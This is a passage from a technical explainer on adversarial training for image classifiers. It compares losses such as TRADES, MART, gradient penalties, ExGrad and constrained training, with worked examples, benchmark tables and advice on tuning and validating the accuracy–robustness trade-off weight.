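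It isn't obvious that this second part works, because adjusting the parameters also changes which δ is worst. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, shows that for smooth functions the gradient computed at the worst δ gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Its conditions do not quite hold for these networks, which have kinks, and PGD finds the worst δ only approximately. In the experiments, though, the loss under attack fell steadily during training.

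This objective still constrains clean accuracy. The unaltered picture is itself an allowed input (δ = 0), so the worst-case loss is never smaller than the clean loss, and reducing the worst-case loss lowers the upper limit on the clean loss. But the objective has no number a developer can adjust if the network is too inaccurate on clean pictures. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way had 87.3% clean accuracy, 7.9 points lower than the 95.2% reached with ordinary training. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.3, clean accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, from 99.2% to 98.8%, and the network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack in the test.

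### TRADES and the boundary error

The TRADES loss of Zhang and colleagues brings back the separate clean term, which stands in for the natural error, and adds a second term for the boundary error. The boundary error also needs a smooth substitute. To build one, take the case of two classes and let f(x) be a score whose sign gives the classifier's answer. If a picture x is classified correctly but some allowed x′ gets a different answer, f(x) and f(x′) have opposite signs and their product is negative. Now take a loss function φ that is never negative and is at least 1 whenever its input is zero or less. One example is the hinge loss, φ(a) = max(0, 1 − a). Every picture that counts towards the boundary error then contributes at least 1 to the average on the right:

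boundary error ≤ average over x of max over x′ of φ( f(x) · f(x′) / λ )

The bound holds for any positive λ. Its right-hand side does not contain the label because the sign of f(x) already equals the label on correctly classified pictures, and including the misclassified ones can only make the bound looser.

For more than two classes, and in the form that most later papers use, the loss is

TRADES loss = L(θ, x, y) + β · max over x′ of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

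The trade-off weight β replaces 1/λ. The clean term is the same as in stability training, and the second term has almost the same form, but x′ now comes from an attack that increases the divergence between the two outputs rather than the loss on the true label. The attack cannot start at x, where the divergence and its gradient are both zero, so the program first adds a tiny amount of noise to x and then takes ten PGD steps. The program then adjusts the parameters to lower both terms together.

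Zhang and colleagues proved that their bound is tight, meaning that it cannot be improved for some data distributions. They also checked it on a network that tells handwritten ones from threes, where the two sides of their full inequality differed by less than 0.007. The loss used in practice departs from the theorem. It drops a transformation of the first term, relies on β to compensate, and is extended to many classes by analogy. The derivation is a good reason to try the loss, but it does not guarantee how a trained network will perform.

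A small example from the TRADES paper shows the effect of the weight β. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the label switches every time the input increases by ε. A classifier that follows the labels has 0% natural error but 100% robust error, since an attacker can always move the input to where the label is different. A classifier that always gives the same answer has 50% natural error and 50% robust error. The TRADES loss is lower for the first classifier when β is close to zero. When β is very large, the loss is lower for the constant classifier, which minimises the second term because its output never changes.

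On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues compared several losses at a budget of 0.031, using the same 20-step PGD attack:

| Training loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stability training with noise | 94.64 | 0.15 |
| Clean loss plus attacked loss | 85.25 | 45.89 |
| Worst case alone | 87.30 | 47.04 |
| TRADES, weight 1 | 88.64 | 49.14 |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 84.92 | 56.61 |

With a weight of 1, TRADES was better than worst-case training on both measures. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the worst-case figures come from the earlier team's model and small differences in training can change accuracy by a point or two. With a weight of 6, robust accuracy was more than nine points higher than with worst-case training, a gain that is harder to explain by such differences, while clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower. TRADES also won a 2018 competition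 with about 2,000 entries, on pictures from 200 classes, in which the defenders did not reveal their networks' gradients.

The TRADES penalty may work less well when there are many classes. *THAT* (2021) argues that most of the penalty can come from classes to which the network gives almost no probability, although these classes hardly affect its answer.

### A worked example

The differences between these losses are easiest to see in a linear classifier with two features. Its score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with weights (1, 2). For the input (1, 0.2) with label +1, the margin, which is the label times the score, is 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. An attacker may change each feature by up to 0.3.

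For a linear classifier, as Goodfellow and colleagues noted, one gradient step finds the exact worst change. Each feature moves by the full budget against the sign of its weight, so the margin falls by

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂|) = 0.3 × 3 = 0.9

The attacked input is (0.7, −0.1) and its margin is 0.5. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)), which gives 0.220 for the clean input and 0.474 for the attacked one.

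For TRADES, the classifier's probability for the correct label is 0.802 on the clean input and 0.622 on the attacked one. The KL divergence between these outputs is 0.076. The attack could have pushed the margin up to 2.3 instead, making the classifier more confident, but this would give a divergence of only 0.053. With a weight of 6 on the divergence, the TRADES loss is 0.220 + 6 × 0.076, or about 0.67.

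The three values are not comparable, and training depends on their slopes. The table shows how one step of gradient descent changes each weight, with the step size set to 1.

| Loss | Value | Change to w₁ | Change to w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.220 | +0.198 | +0.040 |
| Attacked (worst case) | 0.474 | +0.264 | −0.038 |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 0.67 | +0.096 | −0.240 |

The clean loss raises both weights, because both features have the same sign as the label. The attacked loss lowers w₂, because the second feature is only 0.2, less than the attack budget, so the attacker can reverse its sign. That feature adds 0.4 to the clean margin, but the attack on it subtracts 0.6. The first feature keeps its sign under attack, and the attacked loss raises w₁ even more than the clean loss does. An equal mix of the two losses raises w₁ by 0.231 and leaves w₂ almost unchanged.

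TRADES lowers w₂ about six times as strongly as the attacked loss does. It raises w₁ only a little, because a larger w₁ improves the clean margin but also makes the output more sensitive to the attack. Tsipras and colleagues studied the same choice between a fragile and a sturdy feature. Here, the weight of 6 determines how strongly training reduces reliance on the fragile one.

A penalty on large weights would also reduce sensitivity, but it is added to the loss, whereas the attacked loss subtracts ε · (|w₁| + |w₂|) from the margin inside the loss, as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out. Once the attacked margin is large, the attacked loss is nearly flat and has little effect on the weights, while a separate penalty would continue to shrink them. On MNIST, even a small penalty of this kind on the first layer left their network with more than 5% error on the training set.

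### Paying attention to mistakes

The second term of the TRADES loss is zero if a network gives the same wrong answer for every perturbation within the budget. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) describes this as a problem because the loss pulls the clean and attacked outputs together whether or not the clean output is correct.

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, examined how much misclassified training pictures affect robustness. They first trained a small CIFAR-10 network adversarially, and it misclassified 13% of the unaltered training pictures. When they retrained it without attacking those pictures, its robustness on the test set dropped sharply. Robustness hardly changed when they instead left an equal number of correctly classified pictures unattacked.

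Their loss, MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training), attaches the label to the attacked picture and varies the strength of the second term:

MART loss = BCE( p(x′), y ) + λ · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) ) · (1 − p(y | x))

BCE, or boosted cross-entropy, is cross-entropy plus a penalty on the most probable wrong class. In this formula λ is the weight, unlike the λ in the TRADES derivation. The last factor falls from near 1 to near 0 as the network assigns more probability to the correct label on the clean picture. In the worked example it is 0.198, so a nominal weight of 6 would give an effective weight of about 1.2.

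With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues reported 55.57% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD for MART, 50.25% for TRADES and 47.55% for worst-case training. Clean accuracy was 83.07%, 82.90% and 84.44%, respectively. On a larger network, MART's lead over TRADES shrank to about two points when they compared each method at its best point during training. Some of MART's gain came from its boosted cross-entropy rather than its treatment of misclassified images, since robustness fell substantially when they used ordinary cross-entropy instead. They did not test with AutoAttack, which makes the size of the lead less certain.

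### Penalising the gradient instead of attacking

All the losses above except stability training run an attack at every step. A cheaper idea is to estimate the damage from the slope at the clean picture. On the linear approximation behind FGSM, the damage is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, and training can penalise this directly:

gradient penalty loss = a · L(θ, x, y) + b · ε · ‖∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖₁

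The norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values, and a and b are weights. The program computes the gradient with respect to the picture, takes its norm, and differentiates that norm with respect to the parameters, a procedure called double backpropagation.

In the worked example, the slopes of the clean loss have absolute values 0.198 and 0.396, so the estimated damage is 0.3 × 0.593 = 0.178. The clean loss plus this estimate is 0.398, while the true attacked loss is 0.474. The estimate misses 0.076 because the loss curves upward as the margin shrinks. That is also the value of the KL term, and the match is exact for any linear classifier with two classes and cross-entropy loss:

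attacked loss = clean loss + gradient penalty + KL divergence

A gradient penalty with equal weights therefore omits the part of the damage that TRADES measures. As the budget shrinks, that part shrinks faster, so the estimate should be most accurate when the budget is small.

For years the method gave poor results. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a network trained with a gradient penalty had 95.34% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Ordinary training gave the same clean accuracy, so the penalty seems to have had hardly any effect at the strength they used.

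In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba obtained much better results on ImageNet with a Swin Transformer, a modern image network. They set a to 0.8 and b to 1.2, and started all three models from a network that already classified ImageNet well. They measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust, 1/255 | Robust, 2/255 | Robust, 4/255 |
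|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
| Worst case, 3 PGD steps | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 |

The network trained with the penalty came within 4.5 points of adversarial training at the full budget and had slightly higher clean accuracy, even though it was trained without attacked pictures. At 1/255 the gap was 0.4 points, as the curvature argument would suggest. The comparison at small budgets somewhat favours the penalty, though, because the other model was adversarially trained for 4/255, and one trained for 1/255 might have done better there. Small gradients can also cause attacks that follow the gradient to fail, which makes a network look more robust than it is. AutoAttack reduces this risk because it includes an attack that does not use gradients.

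Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced much of the earlier failure to the activation function, the simple nonlinear function that a network applies between its layers. The most common one, ReLU, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs alone, so its slope jumps at zero. Lowering a gradient by gradient descent requires the slope itself to change smoothly. They took a ResNet-50, replaced ReLU with smooth functions, and trained each version with both methods:

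| Activation function | Gradient penalty: clean | Gradient penalty: robust | Worst case: clean | Worst case: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| GeLU (smooth) | 60.34 | 30.00 | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| SiLU (smooth) | 61.84 | 30.58 | 60.58 | 33.40 |

Changing the activation function raised robust accuracy by more than 23 points under the gradient penalty, but by only one or two points under worst-case training. A low initial learning rate and an optimiser that adapts its step sizes were also essential. Developers who use the penalty therefore have less freedom in choosing the network and the training settings.

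### Choosing a loss

It helps to ask how often attacks will occur. Suppose that an attacker alters a share q of the inputs a system receives and leaves the rest alone. Its expected error is then (1 − q) times the natural error plus q times the robust error, which simplifies to

expected error = natural error + q · boundary error

If every input may be attacked, q is 1 and only the robust error matters. Worst-case training targets this error directly and has no trade-off weight to tune. If attacks are rare, a loss with separate terms is a better fit because the developer can give stability less weight. However, the weight β in the TRADES loss does not equal q. Cross-entropy and KL divergence are on different scales, so a weight of 6 does not mean that boundary errors matter six times as much. The developer has to find a suitable weight by experiment.

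Separate terms also help when labels are scarce. The second term of TRADES or stability training compares two outputs of the same network, so it can use unlabelled pictures, but on these pictures nothing corrects an answer that is stable but wrong. Separate terms are also safer when the altered inputs are hard to classify, as with the noisy copies that damaged the ranking network of Zheng and colleagues.

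The amount of computation depends mostly on how training finds x′. A forward pass runs the network on a batch, and a backward pass computes gradients. Each attack step takes one forward and one backward pass, as does each parameter update. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues counted the passes for ordinary training, the gradient penalty and three-step adversarial training, and the other rows use the same counting method.

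| Training | Passes per batch | Relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 1 |
| Stability training with noise | 4 | 2 |
| Gradient penalty | 5 | 2.5 |
| Worst case, 3 PGD steps | 8 | 4 |
| Worst case, 10 PGD steps | 22 | 11 |
| TRADES or MART, 10 PGD steps | about 24 | about 12 |

Measured times for the Swin Transformer agree closely with the counts. Ordinary training took 0.75 seconds per batch, the gradient penalty 1.85 and three-step adversarial training 2.94. The separate clean term in TRADES adds little computation to a ten-step attack, so computation is not a strong reason to prefer worst-case training. Zheng and colleagues avoided most of the extra computation of stability training by first training in the ordinary way and then adjusting only the final layers. In their experiments, this worked as well as using the full loss from the start.

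The older losses are still in use. In 2024, *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* used worst-case training, TRADES and MART as its benchmarks. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) kept the worst-case objective with cross-entropy and worked on reducing the computation the attack needs. One-step attacks would reduce training computation to about twice that of ordinary training, but they often fail suddenly. Within a few epochs (passes through the training set), accuracy under PGD falls to nearly zero while accuracy under FGSM rises sharply. In one such network, trained at a budget of 8/255, accuracy stayed high under an FGSM step of 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, because the network had adapted to steps of a certain length and made errors at shorter ones.

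SORA therefore varies the length of the step at random for each colour value. It also compares the gradients before and after the step. If they agree, the loss is nearly linear and longer steps are safe. If they diverge, the method shortens the steps for the next batch. Training already computes both gradients, so the check adds almost no computation. Teymourian and colleagues report that SORA, with one group of settings, prevented the collapse on all the data sets and networks they tried. They also report that it matched or exceeded the robustness of earlier one-step methods, with higher clean accuracy. If this holds up elsewhere, weaker substitutes such as the gradient penalty will largely lose their main advantage, which is that they need less computation.

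## Setting the balance between the goals

When a loss has separate terms for accuracy and stability, the developer must choose a trade-off weight for the stability term. A higher weight usually produces a network that resists more attacks but does worse on clean pictures. The best network depends on how much each goal matters in use, but some networks are poor choices whatever the priorities.

### The Pareto front

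One network dominates another if its clean and robust accuracy are both at least as high and at least one of them is higher. The networks that no other network dominates make up the Pareto front. Moving along the front always raises one accuracy and lowers the other.

The usual way to trace the front is to train the same network several times, changing only the weight. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results for TRADES, raising the weight from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy by 3.7 points and raised accuracy under PGD by 7.5 points. *ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three weights on a smaller network, WideResNet-28-4, and also used AutoAttack, which is harder to withstand. Its results, averaged over three runs, include adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which makes small adversarial changes to the network's parameters as well as to the images, and the paper's own method,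 also called ExGrad, whose "radius" setting is explained below.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.00 | 53.41 | 49.12 |
| TRADES, weight 3 | 84.94 | 50.23 | 47.51 |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 84.21 | 52.33 | 49.53 |
| TRADES, weight 9 | 82.40 | 53.12 | 49.88 |
| AWP | 82.62 | 56.48 | 51.07 |
| ExGrad, radius 0.8 | 83.75 | 56.51 | 51.25 |
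| ExGrad, radius 1.0 | 81.19 | 58.95 | 50.71 |
| ExGrad, radius 1.2 | 79.77 | 59.23 | 49.96 |

Increasing the weight from 3 to 6 lowers clean accuracy by 0.73 points and raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.02 points. Increasing it from 6 to 9 lowers clean accuracy by another 1.81 points and raises accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.35, so 6 is a better choice than 9 for most purposes. The 0.73-point drop is uncertain because clean accuracy at weight 3 had a standard deviation of 1.84 points across the three runs.

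Sweeping one method's settings shows only the best trade-offs that method can reach, and another method may do better. For example, AWP dominates TRADES with weight 9. On clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, the Pareto front among these eight rows consists of TRADES with weights 3 and 6 and ExGrad with radius 0.8.

### Points that a weighted sum misses

If an attacker alters a share q of the inputs, the expected error is 1 − q times the natural error plus q times the robust error. TRADES with weight 6 is on the front, but it does not have the lowest expected error for any value of q. It beats TRADES with weight 3 only if q is above 26.5%, and ExGrad with radius 0.8 only if q is below 21.1%.

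A plot of the networks, with clean accuracy on one axis and robust accuracy on the other, shows why. Networks with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the network with the highest sum is the last one this line touches as it moves outwards. If the front has a dent, the last network touched is never one inside it. TRADES with weight 6 has 49.53% robust accuracy at 84.21% clean accuracy, while a network on the straight line between its two neighbours would have 49.80% at the same clean accuracy. This dent is smaller than the variation between runs, so it may not be real, but it shows how a weighted sum can miss a network.

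Someone who needs at least 84% clean accuracy would still want that network. Only two of the eight reach 84%, TRADES with weight 3 and TRADES with weight 6, and the second is more robust. (Choosing at random between the two neighbours for each input would do slightly better on average, if random answers are acceptable.)

The same geometry applies to training, with losses in place of accuracies. A dent in the front of the two accuracies need not appear in the front of the two losses, which is why training on a weighted loss could find this network. But if the front of the losses does have a dent, no weighted loss has its minimum there. As the developer raises the weight, the best solution jumps from one side of the dent to the other, so trying more finely spaced weights doesn't help.

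### When the gradients conflict

Training also has to reach the front, and the two losses can pull the parameters in opposite directions on the way. Take a network with two parameters, a clean-loss gradient of (1, 0) and an attacked-loss gradient of (−2, 1). Their sum is

(1, 0) + (−2, 1) = (−1, 1)

Gradient descent moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the sum of the gradients, so with step size s it changes them by s · (1, −1). To a first approximation, each loss changes by the dot product of its own gradient and this move. The attacked loss falls by 3s, but the clean loss rises by s.

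A different mixture avoids this. Among all weighted averages of the two gradients, the shortest is

0.7 · (1, 0) + 0.3 · (−2, 1) = (0.1, 0.3)

and a step against it lowers both losses by 0.1s. If the shortest average has length zero, no small step lowers both losses to first order, which is a necessary condition for being on the front. The rule has two drawbacks. Progress is slow, since the attacked loss falls by 0.1s rather than 3s. It also stops at whichever point of this kind it reaches first, so the developer has no say in the balance.

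In *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that such conflict is the main reason a fixed weighted average gives a poor trade-off. They define a measure of conflict that combines the lengths of the two gradients with the angle between them, and prove an upper bound on it that grows with the square of the perturbation budget. In a simple classifier that tells handwritten ones from twos, the measured conflict grew at almost that rate. They also say that training gets stuck at an inferior point when the two gradients are equal and opposite. This part of their argument is weak, because no small step from such a point can lower both losses, so the point may well be on the front.

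The CA-AT method sets a target γ for the cosine between the update and the clean gradient. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. If the cosine between the clean and attacked gradients is already above γ, CA-AT uses the clean gradient alone. Otherwise, it adds just enough of the clean gradient to the attacked gradient to reach γ.

In the example above, the cosine is −0.89. With γ = 0.8, the program adds 3.33 times the clean gradient, which gives (1.33, 1). A step against this vector lowers the clean loss by 1.33s and raises the attacked loss by 1.67s. In this example, only a γ between 0 and about 0.45 would lower both losses, but Xue and colleagues used values from 0.7 to 1. At these settings, the rule mostly gives priority to clean accuracy, which they say they intended.

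Their results look much better than this suggests. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with γ = 0.8. Compared with an equal mix of clean and attacked loss, clean accuracy rose from 82.39% to 86.59% and accuracy under PGD from 47.03% to 74.42%. But the same CA-AT network had only 35.17% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its accuracy under PGD also fell only to 70.33% when the attack budget rose to 32/255, four times the training budget. A working attack should do far more damage at that budget, so PGD was probably failing to find changes that would fool the network.

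To rule this out, they ran Square, an attack that uses no gradients, and the CA-AT network kept 73.44% accuracy. But an ordinarily trained network kept 70.30% under the same attack, and such networks normally have almost no robustness at the usual budget. The attack as they ran it was therefore too weak to rule out that possibility.

### Separate networks, weaker attacks and subtracted gradients

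Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, avoid adding the gradients at all. They train two copies of the network, one on clean pictures and one on attacked pictures, each with its own learning rate. A third set of parameters, the global ones, follows a running average of the two:

global ← 0.999 · global + 0.001 · ( γ · attacked copy + (1 − γ) · clean copy )

Here the mixing ratio γ replaces the trade-off weight. The copies train separately for the first 75 of 120 epochs. After that, the program overwrites both copies with the global parameters at regular intervals. This stops them from drifting apart, since averaging the parameters of two networks generally works only if the networks are close to each other. The final network is no larger than an ordinary one. The clean copy adds about two passes per batch to the 22 that ten-step adversarial training already takes.

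On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, Wang and colleagues' method reached 89.09% clean accuracy and 46.07% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 84.32% and 44.37% for adversarial training. The gains were smaller on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and a perturbation budget of 4/255, where clean accuracy rose from 64.02% to 65.48% and robust accuracy from 34.96% to 35.88%. Wang and colleagues also prove a bound on the error of the global network, but the proof assumes convex losses, which neural networks don't have.

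Another approach varies the strength of the attack from picture to picture. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked at training pictures that a network classifies correctly but that an attack with a tenth of the budget, 0.8/255, can make it misclassify. They found that the strength of the attack on these pictures during training made little difference to the network's robustness but affected its clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the remaining pictures reduced robustness sharply. If this is right, full-strength attacks on the most fragile pictures lower clean accuracy and add almost no robustness.

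Their method, RAAT, therefore attacks the fragile pictures with only a tenth of the budget. It also adds a consistency term. RAAT makes two randomly cropped and flipped copies of a picture, attacks both and blends the results in a random proportion. The consistency term penalises the difference between the network's output on this blend and its outputs on the two unattacked copies, blended in the same proportion. In ablations, each part alone improved both clean and robust accuracy. The full method, again with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, had 83.69% clean accuracy and 47.94% under AutoAttack, compared with 82.92% and 46.74% for adversarial training. With a larger WideResNet-28-10, clean accuracy was practically unchanged and robust accuracy rose by 0.80 points.

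ExGrad chooses new weights for every batch by measuring what each gradient would do. The program computes three gradients: one on clean pictures, one on attacked pictures, and one on attacked pictures with the parameters perturbed as in AWP. It takes a small trial step along each, records how the margins of the attacked pictures change, and restores the parameters. (The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score.) It then finds the three coefficients that are predicted to improve these margins most, subject to two conditions:

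- the coefficients add up to 1;
- the square root of the sum of their squares is at most the radius R.

These conditions allow negative coefficients, and the program has no goal to meet on clean pictures because it uses only the margins of attacked ones. It soon began to subtract the clean gradient. With R = 0.8, the clean coefficient was negative in 58.4% of batches in the first epoch and in nearly all of them soon afterwards. The combined update usually still had a positive component along the clean gradient, because the two attacked gradients overlap with it.

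Ye and colleagues tested whether the subtraction matters by fixing the clean coefficient and letting the program choose the other two, with R = 1.0. Lowering the clean coefficient from 0.1 to 0, −0.1 and −0.2 raised accuracy under PGD from 55.53% to 56.44%, 57.12% and 57.40%. Clean accuracy fell from 84.91% to 83.27%, 81.81% and 81.17%. The coefficient works like a trade-off weight, except that it can become negative, unlike the weights in an ordinary mixed loss.

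Raising the radius from 0.8 to 1.2 increases accuracy under PGD by 2.7 points but reduces both clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, a stronger test (see the table at the start of the section). The program measures margins on pictures made by PGD, so a large radius probably fits the network to that attack. At radius 0.8, ExGrad beats AWP on CIFAR-10 by 1.13 points of clean accuracy and by 0.18 points under AutoAttack, though the second difference is within the variation between runs. The gains over AWP are more convincing on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, at 3.84 points of clean accuracy and 1.75 points under AutoAttack. An epoch with ExGrad takes 1.45 times as long as one with AWP.

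### Which gains are comparable

Generalist, RAAT and CA-AT all have results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. ExGrad's results are for a different network, so they can't be compared with these. The last two columns of the table give the difference from the same paper's result for plain adversarial training. "Equal mix" is the average of the clean loss and the attacked loss.

| Method | Tested in | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Clean gain | Robust gain |
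|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist, two copies | *Generalist++* | 89.09 | 46.07 | +4.77 | +1.70 |
| TRADES, weight 1 | *Generalist++* | 87.88 | 40.32 | +3.56 | −4.05 |
| Equal mix | *Generalist++* | 87.34 | 40.06 | +3.02 | −4.31 |
| RAAT | *Robust Alignment* | 83.69 | 47.94 | +0.77 | +1.20 |
| TRADES, weight 6 | *Robust Alignment* | 79.67 | 47.62 | −3.25 | +0.88 |
| CA-AT, γ = 0.8 | *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* | 86.59 | 35.17 | not reported | not reported |

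Results for plain adversarial training differ between the first two papers by 1.4 points of clean accuracy and 2.4 points of robust accuracy because the teams used different learning rates and numbers of epochs. Differences of that size between rows from different papers therefore mean little. The CA-AT result is still hard to defend, because the equal mix of losses, which CA-AT was meant to improve on, beats it here by 0.75 points on clean images and 4.89 points under AutoAttack.

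Generalist has the largest gain in clean accuracy and also gains robustness, so it is the strongest of these candidates where clean accuracy matters most. Some of its advantage may come from the running average rather than the separate copies. *Robust Alignment* lists a network of nearly the same design, PreActResNet-18, that reached 83.50% clean and 49.89% robust accuracy with adversarial training and averaged parameters. Wang and colleagues' own method, built into a training program that also averages parameters, reached 82.76% and 51.65% on that design, so it had slightly lower clean accuracy but higher robust accuracy.

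Some papers avoid this difficulty by combining the two accuracies into one score, but the choice of score can change which method ranks higher. The plain mean is the accuracy to expect if attackers alter half of all inputs. The harmonic mean, 2CR/(C + R) for clean accuracy C and robust accuracy R, gives more weight to the lower accuracy. In the same comparison of PreActResNet-18 networks, the method KD+SWA has 84.06% clean and 49.82% robust accuracy, while ReBAT has 82.09% and 50.72%. KD+SWA has the higher mean, 66.94 to 66.41, but ReBAT has the higher harmonic mean, 62.70 to 62.56.

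### A limit in place of a weight

A developer often knows the least clean accuracy that users will accept, but not how many points of it a point of robustness is worth. Constrained training uses this kind of knowledge directly:

minimise the attacked loss, subject to: clean loss ≤ ρ

The developer sets ρ, and a multiplier ν takes the place of the trade-off weight. Training alternates two updates. It first takes a gradient step on the attacked loss plus ν times the clean loss, and then adjusts the multiplier:

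ν ← max( 0, ν + s · (clean loss − ρ) )

Suppose that ρ = 0.5, s = 0.1 and ν = 1. If the clean loss is 0.8, ν rises by 0.03 per step. After a hundred such steps it reaches 4, so the clean loss counts four times as much as before. Once the clean loss falls to 0.4, ν shrinks by 0.01 per step. If ν falls to zero, the limit on the clean loss isn't raising the attacked loss, and the developer could tighten it. Otherwise, ν settles at roughly the amount by which the attacked loss would fall for each unit the limit is relaxed.

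*Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* (2021) develops this approach. A semi-infinite problem has finitely many parameters but infinitely many constraints, here one for every allowed change to a picture. The paper uses duality theory, which relates a constrained problem to a problem about its multipliers, to derive its algorithm. The algorithm samples changes at random, favouring those with a high loss, instead of searching for the single worst one. PGD is a special case.

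In principle, a limit can pick out a point inside a dent, because the goal is the lowest attacked loss at a given clean loss and not the lowest weighted sum of the two. The multiplier update may still fail to find that point. For any fixed ν, training minimises a weighted sum, so near a dent ν can swing back and forth while the network alternates between the two sides. The limit also applies to the loss on training pictures, and a clean loss of 0.5 does not correspond to any particular test accuracy, so the developer has to try a few values of ρ, just as with a weight.

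### More than two goals

With five values for each weight, a sweep takes five training runs for two goals, 25 for three and 125 for four. Adding a third goal also tends to reduce performance on the first two. The three-copy version of Generalist adds a copy trained against attacks measured by the l-2 norm, with a budget of 128/255. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under l-2 attacks from 58.11% to 63.40%, but lowered clean accuracy from 89.09% to 88.03% and accuracy under l-infinity attacks from 46.07% to 43.23%.

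Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, consider 21 attacks at once. Three are norm-limited, one uses a model of human perception, and the other 17 imitate effects such as fog, blur and JPEG compression. To see how the goals interact, they took a network already robust to l-infinity attacks, trained it for three more epochs against one attack, and measured the change in its accuracy under each of the others. Training against norm-limited attacks helped with most of the imitated effects, but training against most of those effects reduced robustness to norm-limited attacks. The changes over all pairs added up to a net loss, so training against one attack after another would do more harm than good.

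Generating all 21 attacks for every batch would be too slow, and picking one at random can move the parameters too far in one direction if the same attack comes up several times running. Their method, CAS, treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines while playing them. Each attack has a score, and a higher score makes the program more likely to use that attack next. The score rises for three reasons:

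- the loss under that attack has recently been falling, so training on it is paying off;
- the losses under other attacks fell during periods when the program used it often;
- the program has used it rarely so far and knows little about its effect.

For the second part, suppose the loss under fog falls from 1.2 to 1.0 between two uses of fog, and three of the ten batches counted in between used blur. Blur then receives three tenths of the credit, 0.3 · log(1.2/1.0) = 0.055, before any weighting for the importance of fog. The logarithm makes a 10% improvement count the same however large an attack's loss is. Sharing credit by frequency is crude, because another attack may have caused the improvement, but it requires no extra measurements. Wang and colleagues report better overall robustness than earlier methods with little computation. The bandit reduces the computation, but the developer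 still chooses the importance of each attack and the weight of the clean loss.

*Holistic Deep Learning*, by Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues, combines accuracy and robustness with two other goals, sparsity and "stability". A sparse network uses few of its parameters. By "stability" they mean that performance varies little when the same data are divided differently into training and validation sets, so a network that is stable in this sense can still change its answer when a few pixels change. They tested combinations of the four goals on tabular and image data, and recommend which loss to use for which priorities.

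### Choosing and validating a weight

Before training, the developer should write down what the system needs, either as a minimum clean accuracy or as an estimate of the share of inputs that attackers will alter. Doing this afterwards makes it too easy to justify whichever network looks best.

The next step is to set aside some training pictures for validation, say 5,000 of the 50,000 in CIFAR-10, and use them to make every choice. Ye and colleagues instead kept the version of the network from each run with the highest PGD accuracy on the test set. Because they did this for every method, the comparison is reasonably fair, but all the figures are somewhat too high as estimates for new pictures.

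The range of weights worth trying depends on the loss. In *Robust Alignment*, the most robust networks came from weights of about 6 to 8 for TRADES and MART (a variant that penalises misclassified pictures more), but from 1 to 3 for the two losses with a consistency term. For TRADES, 1, 3, 6 and 9 make a reasonable first set. Everything else, including the number of epochs and the learning rates, should stay the same between runs. One run per weight is enough to rule out the clearly unsuitable ones. The remaining two or three need at least three runs each, because chance differences between runs can exceed the effect of the weight.

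PGD is fast enough to track progress during training, but the final candidates need to be tested with AutoAttack. In the first table, the ExGrad radius with the best PGD score is 1.2, but it has the worst clean accuracy and AutoAttack score of the three. A large gap between the two attack scores, as with CA-AT, is a reason to distrust the network rather than average them.

The developer can remove the dominated networks and pick from the rest the one that best meets the written requirement. If the requirement falls between the results at two weights, training at a few more values between them is worthwhile. The developer uses the test set only once, at the end. For a robust accuracy near 50%, the choice of pictures alone gives a standard error of 0.5 points with 10,000 test pictures and 0.7 points with 5,000 validation pictures. If the chosen network misses the requirement on the test set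 and the developer tries other weights and tests again, the test set becomes a second validation set, and the developer needs new pictures to get an unbiased final figure.

A weight chosen by a sweep holds only for the budget, network and data used in that sweep, so changing any of them requires a new one.

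## Using more data and larger models to recover accuracy

More training images and larger networks can shift the Pareto front so that clean and robust accuracy rise together, whereas changing the trade-off weight only moves a network along the front.

### Why stability takes more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that a classifier can be both accurate and stable and still take far more examples to find than one that is only accurate. Their task has two equally likely labels, y = +1 or −1, and d features:

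xᵢ = y · μᵢ + noise with standard deviation σ

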